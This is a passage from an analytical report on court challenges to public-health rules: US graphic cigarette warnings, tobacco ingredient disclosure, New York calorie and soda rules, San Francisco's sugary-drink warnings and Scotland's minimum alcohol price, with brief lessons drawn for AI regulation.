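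The final rule, issued in June 2011, added a telephone number for help with quitting, 1-800-QUIT-NOW. Five companies sued, arguing that the pictures turned every pack into an advertisement against their own product. They accepted the nine sentences and did not dispute that Congress could require health warnings.

In August 2012 the court agreed by two votes to one. Judge Janice Rogers Brown did not apply the lenient *Zauderer* test, because the FDA was not correcting any deception and the pictures were meant more to provoke emotion than to convey facts. One picture, of a man in a T-shirt reading "I QUIT", gave smokers no information about their health. Brown instead used the *Central Hudson* test, which required the FDA to show that the pictures would directly advance its stated interest in reducing the number of people who smoke.

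The most damaging evidence came from the FDA's own cost-benefit analysis. The agency had compared smoking trends in the United States with those in Canada, which had introduced graphic warnings a decade earlier. It estimated that the warnings would lower the American smoking rate by 0.088 percentage points, and admitted that this was "in general not statistically distinguishable from zero". The Australian government's estimate for plain packs with larger warnings was about six times as large. Among roughly 240 million American adults, a drop of 0.088 points would still have meant about 210,000 fewer smokers, but the FDA couldn't show that the effect was real. Tobacco Control Laws' *R.J. Reynolds Tobacco Co. v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration* (2012) quotes the court's conclusion that the agency "failed to present any data" that its warnings would reduce smoking rates.

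In its *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2012), the FDA asked the full court to rehear the case, complaining that the majority wanted proof that pictures had directly caused a material fall in smoking in other countries. Such proof was hard to provide because those countries had usually raised taxes or restricted advertising in the same years. The WTO panel in the Australian case was later more lenient on this point.

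The FDA also argued, as Judge Judith Rogers had in dissent, that informing people about a deadly product is reason enough for a warning. The majority answered that the agency had not claimed this interest, and the record partly supports this. The FDA's proposal opened with the aim of reducing the number of smokers, but when the companies pointed to Canada's disappointing figures, the agency replied that its primary goal was to convey the health consequences. The full court refused to rehear the case. The Justice Department then decided not to seek Supreme Court review, according to Tobacco Control Laws, and the FDA went back to redesign the warnings.

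Two years later, the full D.C. Circuit overruled part of the tobacco decision in *American Meat Institute v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (2014). Meat companies had challenged a rule requiring labels on cuts of meat to name the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. The labels were not meant to correct any deception, but the court held that *Zauderer* can also cover factual disclosures that serve other interests. Brown dissented. The ruling came too late to revive the 2011 pictures, but the FDA could use it to defend the next set.

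### The second set of pictures

The FDA did not use this opening until August 2019, when it proposed a new rule after health groups had sued it over the delay and a federal judge had set deadlines. It issued the final rule in March 2020. This time the FDA wrote that the rule's purpose was to improve public understanding of the effects of smoking, not to get people to quit or keep them from starting.

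The FDA changed its research to match, according to the Southern District of Georgia's decision in *Philip Morris USA Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (2025). After 16 focus groups, the agency had 15 new statements to test. In a first study, the control group read the nine statements that Congress had written, while everyone else read eight of those and one new statement. Ten of the new statements scored significantly better both on whether the information was new to people and on whether they said they had learned something. A second study tested statements with pictures against the existing 1984 warnings. Thirteen did well enough to go into the proposal, and the FDA kept 11. Most concern less familiar harms, such as cataracts, bladder cancer and type 2 diabetes. Each picture shows what its sentence describes, and the warnings no longer include the hotline number.

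A federal judge in Texas rejected these warnings too, on First Amendment grounds, in December 2022. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, reversed that decision in March 2024. It held that the warnings met the *Zauderer* test and were factual and uncontroversial, since a picture can be upsetting and still be accurate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal in November 2024. The change of purpose had worked, because the FDA now had to show only that its pictures were reasonably related to informing people, regardless of how much they affected smoking.

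But the companies had also accused the FDA in their Texas complaint of breaking the Administrative Procedure Act, and no court had yet ruled on those claims. In January 2025 Judge J. Campbell Barker postponed the rule for every company, as Bloomberg Law's *Cigarette Makers Win Halt to Enforcement of FDA Labeling Rule* (2025) reported. Philip Morris USA, which was not part of the Texas case, had sued separately in Georgia within weeks of the Supreme Court's refusal, and in August 2025 the judge there cancelled the whole rule.

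#### Nine warnings or eleven

The objection that succeeded in Texas was mainly that the FDA had 11 warning labels, while the 2009 Act lists nine. The Act makes it illegal to sell a pack without "one of the following labels". The FDA had kept two of the listed labels, dropped the other seven and written nine of its own.

The FDA relied on two clauses. One lets it "adjust" the text of the warnings if this would improve public understanding. The other bars any further statement about smoking and health on packs, except where the FDA requires "additional or different statements". The Georgia judge read that exception as permission to add warnings. In August 2026 Judge Don Willett (2026), in *R J Reynolds Tobacco Company v. Food & Drug Administration*, rejected that reading for the Fifth Circuit and upheld the Texas postponement. He thought the exception covered only statements that the FDA had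 power to require under some other provision, and that the power to adjust a list of warnings did not include adding to it.

Both judges cited *Loper Bright* and used their independent judgment, but they reached opposite answers. Before *Loper Bright*, the FDA could have pointed to their disagreement as a sign that the statute was unclear and the agency's reading was reasonable.

The FDA could have avoided the problem by requiring nine warnings, which would have satisfied Willett's reading. During the consultation, Philip Morris had asked it to cut the proposed 13 to 12 or nine, saying that so many would be difficult to print in equal numbers. Nine warnings might not have ended the case, because Barker also thought the FDA had no power to rewrite the sentences that Congress chose, and the Fifth Circuit left that question open. The legally safest version would probably combine Congress's nine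 sentences with the newer kind of picture, a combination the FDA has never tried. But most smokers already know what those sentences say, and the FDA's studies suggest that its own versions teach people more.

#### The raw data

In Georgia the FDA lost because it had withheld the raw data behind its study reports. It had published hundreds of pages of the reports for comment, but maintained that commenters did not need the data and that its own peer reviewers had not asked for them.

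The data the companies obtained through the lawsuit showed that one of the 1984 warnings, about carbon monoxide, had scored significantly higher than four of the new warnings on whether the information was new to people. The FDA's comparison didn't show this because it used an average of the four old warnings. The agency replied that one old warning was just less stale than the rest. The judge accepted that the point might not have changed the final rule. But under that circuit's precedents, a mistake is harmless only if it clearly had no bearing on either the outcome or the procedure, and the FDA might at least have changed its methods.

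This ruling may be overturned. The Administrative Procedure Act does not explicitly require agencies to publish their data. Judges inferred that duty, and Brett Kavanaugh criticised it as having a "shaky legal foundation" before he joined the Supreme Court. The Georgia judge called the FDA's argument on this point strong but felt bound by precedent. An agency writing a new rule can avoid this risk by releasing anonymised data with the proposal, which is a very small burden compared with losing the rule.

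#### The price of a modest purpose

To uphold the postponement, the Fifth Circuit also had to weigh the harm on each side. The companies would have to spend money redesigning packs and changing their printing systems, and could not recover it because the federal government is immune from such claims. On this reasoning, almost any federal rule that costs companies money causes irreparable harm.

The FDA had a weak case against a delay because it had said that the rule was about understanding and not behaviour. That statement had got the rule past the First Amendment, but it also led Willett to conclude that a delay would not frustrate any urgent goal. The agency's lawyers weakened the case further by not contesting these factors until their reply brief.

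In *Smoke and Mirrors*, Robert Califf (2026), who has led the FDA twice, complains that the rule includes an estimate of compliance costs, about $1.6 billion over ten years, but none of lives saved. He thinks the delay may have led to thousands of additional deaths, cancers, strokes and heart attacks. That is possible, but the FDA could not establish any effect in its 2011 analysis. An agency might do better to keep information as the rule's legal purpose and separately estimate the harm a delay could cause, stating the uncertainty. Companies would quote the weak parts of such an estimate, as they did in 2012, though under *Zauderer* this would hurt the agency less.

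The companies also won a pause for the whole industry. Willett held that the Administrative Procedure Act lets a court postpone the rule itself, not just its use against the companies that sued, so the Supreme Court's 2025 limit on universal injunctions did not help the FDA. James Ho, one of the three judges, did not join that part of the opinion. A company that challenges a federal rule in the Fifth Circuit can therefore still get it postponed for everyone, which it usually cannot do with a state statute.

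Finally, the FDA asked the court to remove only the invalid parts of the rule. The rule had a severability clause, but the agency had never said which of the 11 warnings should survive, and the court refused to choose. The rule would have been easier to save if the FDA had specified nine warnings to keep.

#### Seventeen years

Regulatory Oversight's *Fifth Circuit Affirms Postponement of FDA's Cigarette Graphic Health Warning Rule* (2026) notes that the United States requires no graphic warnings and probably will not for the foreseeable future. The FDA has appealed the Georgia order to the Eleventh Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled by early December 2026. The agency must win both cases to enforce the 2020 rule. If it writes a third rule instead, the Act gives companies 15 months to comply.

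Congress gave its order on 22 June 2009, about 17 and a half years ago. The time divides roughly like this:

| Period | Length | What was happening |
|---|---|---|
| June 2009 to June 2011 | 2 years | The FDA wrote the first rule, within the deadline |
| June 2011 to August 2012 | 1 year 2 months | The companies sued and won |
| August 2012 to March 2020 | 7 years 7 months | The FDA prepared a second rule |
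| March 2020 to December 2026 | 6 years 9 months | The companies challenged the second rule |

Industry suits directly account for about eight of these years, and the FDA's own slowness for much of the rest, although the agency had to start again only because it lost in court in 2012. Under the original timetable, new packs would have appeared in September 2012, so smokers have gone without the pictures for a little over 14 years.

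### Cigarette recipes as property

In 1996 Massachusetts required tobacco companies to give the state a list of each brand's ingredients, in order of relative amount. According to *Takings, trade secrets, and tobacco*, the health department could publish a list if it had a "reasonable scientific basis" for thinking that publication "could reduce risks to public health" and the state's attorney general advised that publication would not be an unconstitutional taking. The companies treated the lists as trade secrets and sued.

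The main precedent was *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984). Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency research data so that it could sell pesticides, and it objected when federal law allowed the agency to publish some of the data and use them to assess rivals' products. The Supreme Court held that a trade secret is property if state law treats it as property, and that the government can take it by publishing it. To decide whether a particular disclosure is a taking, courts weigh the economic loss, the owner's reasonable investment-backed expectations, and the character of the government's action. In *Monsanto* the expectations settled the matter, and they depended on when the company had handed over its data:

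- Before October 1972 the statute did not promise secrecy, so publication would take nothing that Monsanto could reasonably have counted on.
- From October 1972 to September 1978 the statute promised to protect material that a company marked as a trade secret. Publishing such material would be a taking.
- From October 1978 the statute said openly that the agency would disclose safety data. A company that applied for registration anyway had accepted the terms.

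This seems to let governments solve the problem easily by announcing in advance that they will publish. A panel of the First Circuit, the federal appeals court for Massachusetts, upheld the state's law in 2001. Tobacco Control Laws' *Philip Morris v. Reilly* reports that the panel saw no less burdensome alternative and thought the law would help smokers judge whether their brand contained harmful additives.

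The First Circuit then reheard the case and reversed that decision in December 2002. Judge Juan Torruella found a taking, Judge Bruce Selya agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning, and Judge Kermit Lipez dissented (Holland & Knight, 2004). No opinion had the support of a majority of the three judges, so later courts have less reason to follow Torruella's analysis than the outcome suggests.

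Torruella weighed the three factors. Publication would let competitors copy a brand, and the companies had long relied on Massachusetts's protection of trade secrets. The state's justification for removing that protection was weak, because the statute required only that publication "could" reduce risks. Torruella also refused to treat the law as a bargain like the one in *Monsanto*. Monsanto had received a valuable registration in return for its data, while Massachusetts offered only permission to keep selling a legal product. If that were enough, a state could demand almost any property as a condition of doing business there.

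The Supreme Court gave this last point some support in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), when it held that selling raisins is not a special government benefit. But in a much older case, *Corn Products Refining Co. v. Eddy* (1919), the Court upheld a Kansas rule that syrup labels show the percentage of each ingredient. Ordinary food labels must also list ingredients in order of weight, though companies can write "natural flavors" without naming them. The Constitution therefore permits a good deal of compulsory labelling, but a requirement is harder to defend when the label would reveal what makes the product hard to copy. xAI's trade-secret claim against California's training-data law raises the same issue.

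The court in *Reilly* blocked the law instead of leaving the companies to seek compensation afterwards. Such an order might be harder to get today, because the Supreme Court said in *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019) that judges should generally not stop a taking if the owner can sue for compensation. But the prospect of having to pay for the recipes of the country's biggest cigarette brands might still be enough to deter a state.

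Several changes might have saved the law, the most obvious being confidential filing. According to the extract from the opinion in vLex's *Philip Morris, Inc. v. Reilly*, the companies either kept brand-specific lists to themselves or shared them only with a guarantee of confidentiality, so they would have had much less reason to object to filing them confidentially. The health department could still have studied the full recipes.

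Stricter conditions on publication would also have helped. The statute could have limited disclosure to ingredients that the department had found harmful at the amounts used, and left the rest of the recipe secret. Advance notice and a chance to go to court would have answered the companies' complaint that they would lose their property without first getting a proper hearing. Massachusetts did have a safeguard, but it depended on the opinion of the state's own lawyer, whereas Australia's saving clause for plain packaging left the equivalent question to the courts.

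Congress later chose a similar design. Under the 2009 Act, companies must give the FDA the ingredients of every brand, with quantities. The agency must protect the companies' trade secrets, but it must publish the amount of each harmful constituent in each brand.

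## Calorie counts, large sodas and sugar warnings

Trade associations for restaurants and drinks companies went to court to challenge three rules that New York and San Francisco had adopted to reduce obesity. New York lost the first case over its rule requiring some restaurants to post calorie counts, then rewrote the rule and won. It also lost a case over its ban on restaurants serving sugary drinks in large cups. San Francisco lost a case over health warnings on advertisements for sugary drinks. In the cases the cities lost, the courts did not base their decisions on whether obesity was a serious problem.

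### Calories on the menu

New York's Board of Health, an 11-member body that writes the city's health code, adopted its first calorie rule in December 2006. As first written, the rule covered standardised menu items whose calorie content "is made publicly available on or after March 1, 2007". A restaurant that gave calorie figures on its website or tray liners also had to post them on its menus and menu boards, but one that published no figures was exempt. The rule applied to about 2,375 of the city's roughly 23,000 restaurants.

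The city applied its calorie rule only to restaurants that already published calorie counts, so that none would have to analyse its menu from scratch. But this also gave restaurants a reason to stop publishing the counts, and many did. An AI law that applied only to developers who already publish a safety framework would create the same incentive.

The New York State Restaurant Association, which represented over 7,000 restaurants, sued, arguing that federal law preempted the rule. The Nutrition Labeling and Education Act of 1990 requires the Nutrition Facts panel on packaged food. It exempts restaurants from that requirement and lets states and cities set their own labelling rules for them. But the Act also regulates claims that sellers choose to make, such as "low sodium". Restaurants are not exempt from that part, and states and cities cannot impose requirements for such claims that differ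 from the federal ones.

The city argued that a bare number like "100 calories" was not a claim. In *New York State Restaurant Ass'n v. New York City Board of Health* (2007), Judge Richard Holwell thought that was the natural reading of the statute, but the FDA's regulations treated even a bare number as a claim if the seller provided it voluntarily. A restaurant that published its calories therefore made a claim, which triggered the city's rule. Federal rules let restaurants present the figures in a leaflet and calculate them by any reasonable method. The city required them to put the figures on the menu board and use one method of calculation. Federal law displaced the city's requirement because it was not identical to the federal one.

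Holwell also told the city how to fix the rule. Most places considering calorie rules simply planned to impose them on chains, and he wrote that federal law would not preempt a rule that covered, for example, any business with ten or more restaurants under the same name.

#### What the city changed

The New York City Board of Health adopted a new version on 22 January 2008, four months after the ruling. Its *Notice of Adoption of a Resolution to Repeal and Reenact §81.50* (2008) removed the words about publicly available information. The rule now covered any restaurant that was "one of a group of 15 or more" operating nationally and selling substantially the same standardised items.

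The new rule covered about 2,400 restaurants, almost exactly as many as the old one. But a restaurant's duty now depended on the size of its chain, regardless of what it had chosen to say about its food. That made the rule a mandatory labelling requirement, which Congress had left to states and cities. A chain could no longer avoid the rule by removing calorie figures from its website, and the rule now also covered combination meals, for which restaurants had rarely published totals.

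The city also made some concessions. The first version required calorie figures on menu boards to be as large as the item's name or price, whichever was larger. The second let restaurants match either one and included the acceptable parts of the industry's proposed alternative designs.

The city's health department had also gathered new evidence in the spring of 2007 by surveying 11,835 customers leaving 275 restaurants. Only 3.1% of those at chains other than Subway had noticed any calorie information. At Subway, which displayed some figures near the cash register, 31% had noticed it, and those who noticed it bought 48 fewer calories on average than those who had not. The city estimated from this that its rule would reduce the number of obese New Yorkers by at least 150,000 over five years. That estimate is shaky, because people who notice calorie figures may already be watching their weight.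 The survey was much better evidence about where to put the numbers, which was what the restaurants were contesting, since they wanted to use posters, brochures and food wrappers.

#### The second suit

The association sued again and lost, first before a district judge in April 2008 and then in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York. It argued that a city could require nutrition information from restaurants only in the full federal format, and that a calorie count alone was still a claim. Judge Rosemary Pooler wrote in *New York State Restaurant Ass'n v. New York City Board of Health* (2009) that this reading would make the restaurant exemption meaningless, because Congress had expressly allowed local rules for restaurants to differ from the federal ones. The court had invited the FDA to give its view, and the agency sided with the city.

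Both judges accepted the FDA's broad definition of a claim out of deference, and Pooler wrote that the court might otherwise have read the statute differently. Since *Loper Bright*, a judge would have more freedom to prefer the ordinary meaning of "claim", and that reading might have saved even the 2006 rule. But Congress had also told the FDA to write regulations identifying which claims were acceptable, and a court might still defer to those regulations.

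The restaurants' free-speech claim was weaker. They objected to having to "cram" calories "down the throats" of their customers when other nutrients mattered too. Pooler applied the lenient *Zauderer* test because a calorie count is a fact and the restaurants were free to add other information. The association had conceded that it would lose under that test. Its own expert would say only that calorie posting might not reduce obesity.

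The first suit delayed the rule by nine months, from 1 July 2007 to 31 March 2008. The second gained the restaurants little more than some extra time before the city began issuing fines, because the appeals court refused to suspend the rule during the appeal. According to New York City (2009), this was the first menu-labelling rule to take effect in the United States. Congress passed a national requirement in 2010, and the city later revised its rule to match (New York City, *Updated Calorie Labeling Rule for Food Service Establishments*, 2018).

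### The 16-ounce limit

In September 2012 the same Board voted, with one abstention, to stop restaurants from serving sugary drinks in containers larger than 16 fluid ounces (about 470 millilitres). Customers could still buy as many drinks as they wanted. The public consultation had drawn about 32,000 comments in favour and 6,000 against, according to the New York City Board of Health's *Notice of Adoption of an Amendment (§81.53) to Article 81* (2012).

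Six organizations sued the next month, including the American Beverage Association, which represents soft-drink companies. A trial judge struck down the limit in March 2013, the day before it was due to take effect. The judges in the city's first appeal ruled against it unanimously, and in June 2014 New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, also ruled against the city, by four votes to two.

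#### The Boreali factors

The case turned on a precedent about smoking. In the 1980s New York's Public Health Council, a state agency with a general power to deal with public health, restricted smoking in many indoor places. Judge Vito Titone, in *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), held that the Council had taken over the legislature's job. He accepted that the rules would protect non-smokers and that the grant of power was constitutional. But he identified four circumstances which together showed that the agency was making policy of its own. The court considered the same four in the soda case:

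| Factor | Smoking rules | Soda limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agency weighed health against other interests by its own idea of good policy | It exempted bars, small restaurants and conventions, and offered waivers for financial hardship | It weighed health against business profits and personal choice |
| It had no legislative guidance to fill in | The statute gave only a general power over public health | Neither the state nor the city had a law on drinking too much soda |
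| Legislators had tried and failed to agree | About 40 bills since 1975 had failed to pass both houses | The city council had rejected warning labels, taxes and a ban on buying sugary drinks with food stamps |
| The rule needed little technical expertise | The rules were more political and economic than technical | The court found it unnecessary to decide |

The third factor is the hardest to justify. Legislators may leave a subject alone because they trust the agency to deal with it. The factor also rewards an industry for lobbying, since every bill the industry defeats becomes evidence that the agency should not act either.

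#### What the exemptions did

The soda limit did not apply to supermarkets and convenience stores, which a state department inspects, or to drinks that were more than half milk. A New Yorker could buy a 20-ounce cola in a convenience store but not in a restaurant. The trial judge thought these gaps made the rule arbitrary, and the first appeals court saw them as signs of political compromise.

The exemptions were central to *Boreali* because they had no basis in health, but the soda ruling relied much less on exemptions. In *Matter of New York Statewide Coalition of Hispanic Chambers of Commerce* (2014), Judge Eugene Pigott wrote for the majority that the rule's limited scope would not by itself prove that the Board was making policy, and he called cost-benefit analysis "the essence of reasonable regulation". But he concluded that the Board had gone further and decided how much a government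 should interfere with what people choose to drink. The Board could have used warnings or a ban, and he considered its preference for making large drinks merely inconvenient to be a policy choice.

A stricter rule with no exemptions would therefore have failed too, and Pigott wrote that a complete ban on sugary drinks would have raised the same problem. He contrasted such a ban with bans on lead paint and requirements for window guards in high-rise flats, which have a direct safety benefit and involve values that almost everyone shares. He also included calorie counts on menus among the rules that the Board could probably adopt.

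#### The dissent

Judge Susan Read, joined by the chief judge, argued that the Board differed from an ordinary agency because the state legislature had given it broad and independent power over the city's health in the 19th century and had never taken that power away. In 2006 the Board had banned almost all artificial trans fat in restaurant cooking, and the council passed a matching law only after the ban had taken effect.

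Read also attacked the majority's distinction between choosing ends and choosing means, and called its test "virtually inscrutable". She wrote that the Board's end was to protect health, and that the effects on small businesses and personal freedom were drawbacks any sensible regulator would try to reduce. She added that if the rule was as unpopular as its opponents said, they could ask elected politicians to overturn it.

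Her criticism of the test is hard to answer, because almost any rule can pass or fail depending on how broadly a judge describes its purpose, and the majority's examples seem to depend mostly on how controversial a rule is. But under her view of the Board's powers, its health rules would override conflicting laws passed by the elected council, an awkward consequence that she accepted.

More evidence would probably not have helped the city. The health department had answered public comments with a 13-page memorandum citing dozens of studies, and Read relied on it to show that the rule was reasonable. The majority did not need to consider the memorandum, because the Board lacked the power to make the rule, however good its reasons. As with the FDA's tobacco rule in 2000, the straightforward remedy was for elected legislators to pass a clearer law.

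A rule can survive a challenge under *Boreali*. In *Matter of NYC C.L.A.S.H., Inc. v New York State Off. of Parks* (2016), the New York Court of Appeals called *Boreali* "the touchstone" for deciding whether an agency has exceeded its authority, but upheld a smoking ban in parts of the state's parks. A New York agency that writes AI rules under a general instruction to protect the public would face the same test.

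### A warning on a fifth of the advertisement

San Francisco's warning avoided this weakness because the city's elected Board of Supervisors passed it in June 2015. Billboards and posters for sugary drinks had to state, in a warning filling at least 20% of the advertisement, that drinks with added sugar contribute to obesity, diabetes and tooth decay. Television, newspaper and online advertisements were exempt.

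The American Beverage Association and two other trade groups sued on free-speech grounds. In 2016, a district judge refused a preliminary injunction but suspended the ordinance during the appeal. A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, ruled for the industry in 2017. The court then agreed to rehear the case en banc, before 11 judges.

While they were considering it, the Supreme Court decided *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), a case about notices California required from centres that counsel pregnant women against abortion. The Court held that even under *Zauderer* the state had to prove that a compelled notice was neither unjustified nor unduly burdensome. One of its concerns was that a long notice could drown out a centre's own message.

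In *American Beverage Association v. City and County of San Francisco* (2019), all 11 judges agreed that the warning should be blocked. Judge Susan Graber, writing for the majority, accepted that *Zauderer* covers health warnings as well as corrections of misleading advertising, but held that the city had to justify the warning's size. The city's expert said that covering 20% of an ad followed best practice for health warnings. But the city's evidence included research on sugary-drink warnings that took up only 10% of the image, and the city could not show why it needed twice as much of the companies' space.

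San Francisco's warning had to fill 20% of each advertisement, as did the cigarette warnings that Congress ordered in 2009, but the city lost despite the similarity. Graber objected to the evidence for this particular warning, and did not hold that 10% was always lawful or that anything larger was always unlawful. A city with a good study comparing the two sizes might have won.

The other judges reached the same result by different routes:

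- Judge Morgan Christen, joined by the chief judge, would have started with accuracy. The warning mentioned diabetes without saying which type, and sugary drinks do not cause type 1 diabetes. A smaller label would not have cured that.
- Judge Jacqueline Nguyen thought *Zauderer* should apply only to false or misleading advertising. She would have used the harder *Central Hudson* test.
- Judge Sandra Ikuta thought the warning was not purely factual and uncontroversial, so that after *NIFLA* it needed stricter scrutiny.

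The city later shrank the warning to 10% of the advertisement and rewrote it to refer to weight gain and type 2 diabetes. Those changes met Graber's and Christen's objections, but they would not have satisfied a judge who shared Nguyen's or Ikuta's view of the test. The new version does not appear to have taken effect either.

### Scope, authority and burden

The first calorie rule covered the wrong restaurants, and the city fixed this in four months by changing the definition of a covered restaurant. The Board lacked the authority to set the soda limit, a problem it could not have fixed with better drafting or more research. San Francisco had the authority to require a warning, but its record did not support the burden it imposed, so it needed better evidence or a smaller label.

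A newer New York rule mostly avoids all three problems. The New York City Department of Health and Mental Hygiene's *Notice of Adoption of Amendments to Title 24* (2024) requires restaurant chains to put a warning icon on items with at least 50 grams of added sugar, the federal recommended daily limit. It applies to chains with 15 or more locations, the same threshold as the calorie rule, and carries out a law the city council passed in 2023.

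## Scotland's minimum alcohol price and Yukon's cancer labels

In 2012 the Scottish Parliament passed a law to set a minimum price for alcohol. Drinks trade associations fought it in the Scottish courts, the EU's top court and the UK Supreme Court. They lost, but the minimum price didn't take effect until May 2018, almost six years after parliament approved it. In Yukon, a thinly populated territory in northern Canada, the industry didn't sue, but the government stopped putting cancer warnings on bottles after four weeks because it feared a lawsuit.

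### The case against a minimum price

The Alcohol (Minimum Pricing) (Scotland) Act 2012 lets ministers set a minimum price per unit of alcohol (10 millilitres of pure alcohol). They proposed 50 pence. At that price, a 70-centilitre bottle of whisky at 40%, which contains 28 units, would cost at least £14 in a shop. Pubs already charged far more than the minimum, but *Evaluation of Minimum Unit Pricing of Alcohol* estimates that it would affect 47% of the alcohol sold in shops.

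The Scotch Whisky Association sued with two European trade bodies, one for spirits and one for wine. At the time, the Scottish Parliament had no power to pass laws that conflicted with EU law, and Article 34 of the EU treaty bans import quotas and any measure with an equivalent effect. A minimum price has such an effect because foreign producers with low costs can no longer attract customers by charging less. The government conceded this but relied on Article 36, which permits trade restrictions justified to protect health.

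According to the UK Supreme Court's *Scotch Whisky Association and others v The Lord Advocate and another* (2017), ministers promised not to bring the Act into force until the litigation was over. This gave the associations the full benefit of an injunction without a judge having to weigh the harm that the delay might do. Australia, by contrast, enforced plain packaging while its cases continued.

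Lord Doherty, a Scottish judge, ruled for the government in 2013. The associations appealed, and in July 2014 the appeal judges referred six questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which took almost 18 months to answer. The Scottish judges dismissed the appeal in October 2016, and the UK Supreme Court dismissed a further appeal on 15 November 2017.

### The proportionality test

A restriction that relies on Article 36 has to be proportionate. Yves Bot, the advocate general who advised the EU court on the case, set out the test in three steps:

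1. The measure must be suitable, meaning that it can achieve its aim.
2. It must be necessary, meaning that no alternative would achieve the same aim with less restriction of trade.
3. Its benefits must justify the interference with trade.

The government must support its case with evidence, but it does not have to prove that no other conceivable measure would work. The judge asks whether the government's conclusions are reasonable on that evidence.

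By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, the associations accepted that a 50 pence minimum was suitable for achieving the Act's aims. The EU court had left out Bot's third step. Lord Mance, who wrote the Supreme Court's unanimous judgment, suspected that the EU court did not want judges deciding how many prevented deaths would justify a given loss of trade.

He considered the effect on trade anyway and thought it would be minor. Bulgaria was among the most exposed countries, since 97% of its wine on sale in Scottish shops cost less than the minimum, but Bulgarian wine had only 0.3% of the market. The associations complained that Scotland should have studied the wine industries of Romania, Spain, Portugal and Italy. But their own economists had written that nobody could predict the effects of a minimum price with any precision.

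### Why a tax was not a good enough alternative

The second step decided the case. The associations argued that Scotland could get the same health benefits from a higher alcohol tax. A tax raises prices too, but a producer with lower costs can still undercut its rivals. The later courts assumed that a tax would restrict trade less, because Lord Doherty had found that the government failed to show otherwise.

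The Court of Justice of the European Union left it to British judges to decide whether a tax would protect health as well as a minimum price would. Its ruling at first looked like a win for the industry, because the court announced in the headline of its press release, *La loi écossaise introduisant un prix minimum de vente par unité d’alcool* (2015), that the Scottish law was contrary to EU law if less restrictive tax measures were possible.

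To answer that, the government used modelling that University of Sheffield researchers published in April 2016. They estimated that alcohol taxes would have to rise by 28% to prevent as many deaths among heavier drinkers as a 50 pence minimum would. They defined harmful drinkers as men who drink more than 50 units a week and women who drink more than 35.

| Modelled effect | 50p minimum price | 28% tax rise |
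|---|---|---|
| Fewer deaths a year among heavier drinkers | 117 | 117 |
| Extra yearly spending per moderate drinker | £2 | £17 |
| Extra yearly spending per harmful drinker | £6 | £152 |

The tax would also do less for harmful drinkers in poverty, who tend to buy the cheapest alcohol and died from alcohol at about twice the rate of better-off harmful drinkers.

The associations replied that the Act was also meant to reduce drinking across the whole population, so a tax was better because it affected everyone. Bot had found this persuasive. Lord Mance answered that Scotland had never aimed to cut drinking as far as possible regardless of the cost to moderate drinkers. The government had made the same objection to a tax in a memorandum published with the bill in 2012, so it was hard to accuse it of inventing the point for the trial.

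Two other arguments helped the government less. It argued that EU rules prevented Scotland from taxing drinks closely in line with their strength, but Lord Mance was willing to assume that Scotland could have found a way around them. It also pointed out that supermarkets could absorb a tax by selling alcohol at a loss. The associations suggested banning sales below cost, which Lord Mance thought would be hard to enforce and would still raise prices generally.

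The outcome therefore depended heavily on how the government had defined its aim. If it had aimed only to reduce drinking, it would have struggled to explain why a tax was not enough. *Minimum Alcohol Pricing* (2018), an article in the *Modern Law Review*, criticises the Supreme Court for sidestepping the EU court's concerns about necessity, although it calls those concerns "arguably rather ill-considered". The criticism has some force, because a government can make almost any alternative look inadequate by defining its aim narrowly enough.

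### Evidence newer than the Act

The Sheffield study came out four years after parliament passed the Act. In 2012 the government knew that alcohol-related hospital stays were about 7.5 times as common in the most deprived fifth of Scottish communities as in the most affluent fifth. But it had admitted that it lacked the data to model how a minimum price would affect the health of different income groups.

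The EU court held that national judges should consider the evidence available when they rule, and the Scottish appeal judges decided that they could admit newer material. The associations objected that the government had quietly changed its aim from reducing drinking in general to helping poor people who drank extreme amounts. Lord Mance replied that this narrower aim had been part of the policy from the start. He also thought it would be unfair to let the associations attack the policy with new data while stopping the government from defending it with the same data.

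An American federal agency usually has to defend a rule with the reasons and evidence it had when it issued the rule, a limit that hurt the FDA in the 2012 case over its cigarette warnings. Scotland's government could keep improving its case, and its best evidence arrived while the associations were delaying the policy. But newer evidence can also hurt a government, for example if the same policy fails in another country in the meantime.

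The Act also required ministers to report on the policy's effects after five years, and a sunset clause would end minimum pricing after six unless parliament voted to keep it. Both the EU court and the Supreme Court treated these provisions as relevant to proportionality, and Lord Mance called them "a significant factor in favour" of the policy. Nobody could be sure how shops and drinkers would respond, so a trial that parliament would have to review was easier to justify. A legislature could make the same argument for an AI law with similar provisions.

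### Deaths and hospital admissions

The minimum price took effect on 1 May 2018. Wyper, Mackay and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact of alcohol minimum unit pricing on deaths and hospitalisations*, estimated its effect over the next 32 months. They looked only at conditions caused entirely by alcohol, such as alcoholic liver disease. They projected what would have happened without the policy from monthly figures going back to 2012, using England, which had no minimum price, as the control.

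Researchers estimated that Scotland's minimum alcohol price reduced deaths from alcohol by 13.4%, or about 156 a year (95% confidence interval 69 to 243). The improvement was concentrated in the poorest 40% of areas, as the government had hoped. The estimate changed little when they left out the pandemic or used different control groups. When they moved the policy's start date six months earlier as a test, the estimated effect shrank to 2.1%, which is reassuring because there should be no large effect before the policy began.

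The evidence on hospital admissions is much weaker. Wyper and colleagues estimated a 4.1% fall that was not statistically significant, and the estimate became a small rise with some control groups. Admissions for alcohol dependence rose by 7.2%. Admissions for acute problems such as intoxication may also have risen, perhaps because some people spent less on food or switched from cider to spirits.

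The Scottish Government funded the study, and four of the seven authors reported funding from it, although they had published their analysis plan in advance. Opponents of minimum pricing also cite the rise in Scottish deaths from these conditions, from 1,136 in 2018 to 1,277 in 2023. This rise does not refute the study, because the study estimated how many people would have died without the policy. Deaths were rising in England too, and they rose faster there than in Scotland between 2020 and 2021.

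A better reason for caution is that alcohol sales fell by only about 3%, which seems small next to a 13% fall in deaths. Both figures can be right if the heaviest drinkers cut down most, as surveys of household purchases suggest they did. Even so, the estimated fall in deaths was larger and came sooner than the Sheffield researchers had predicted. They expected about 121 fewer deaths a year, and only after 20 years, although their model also counted illnesses that alcohol only partly causes.

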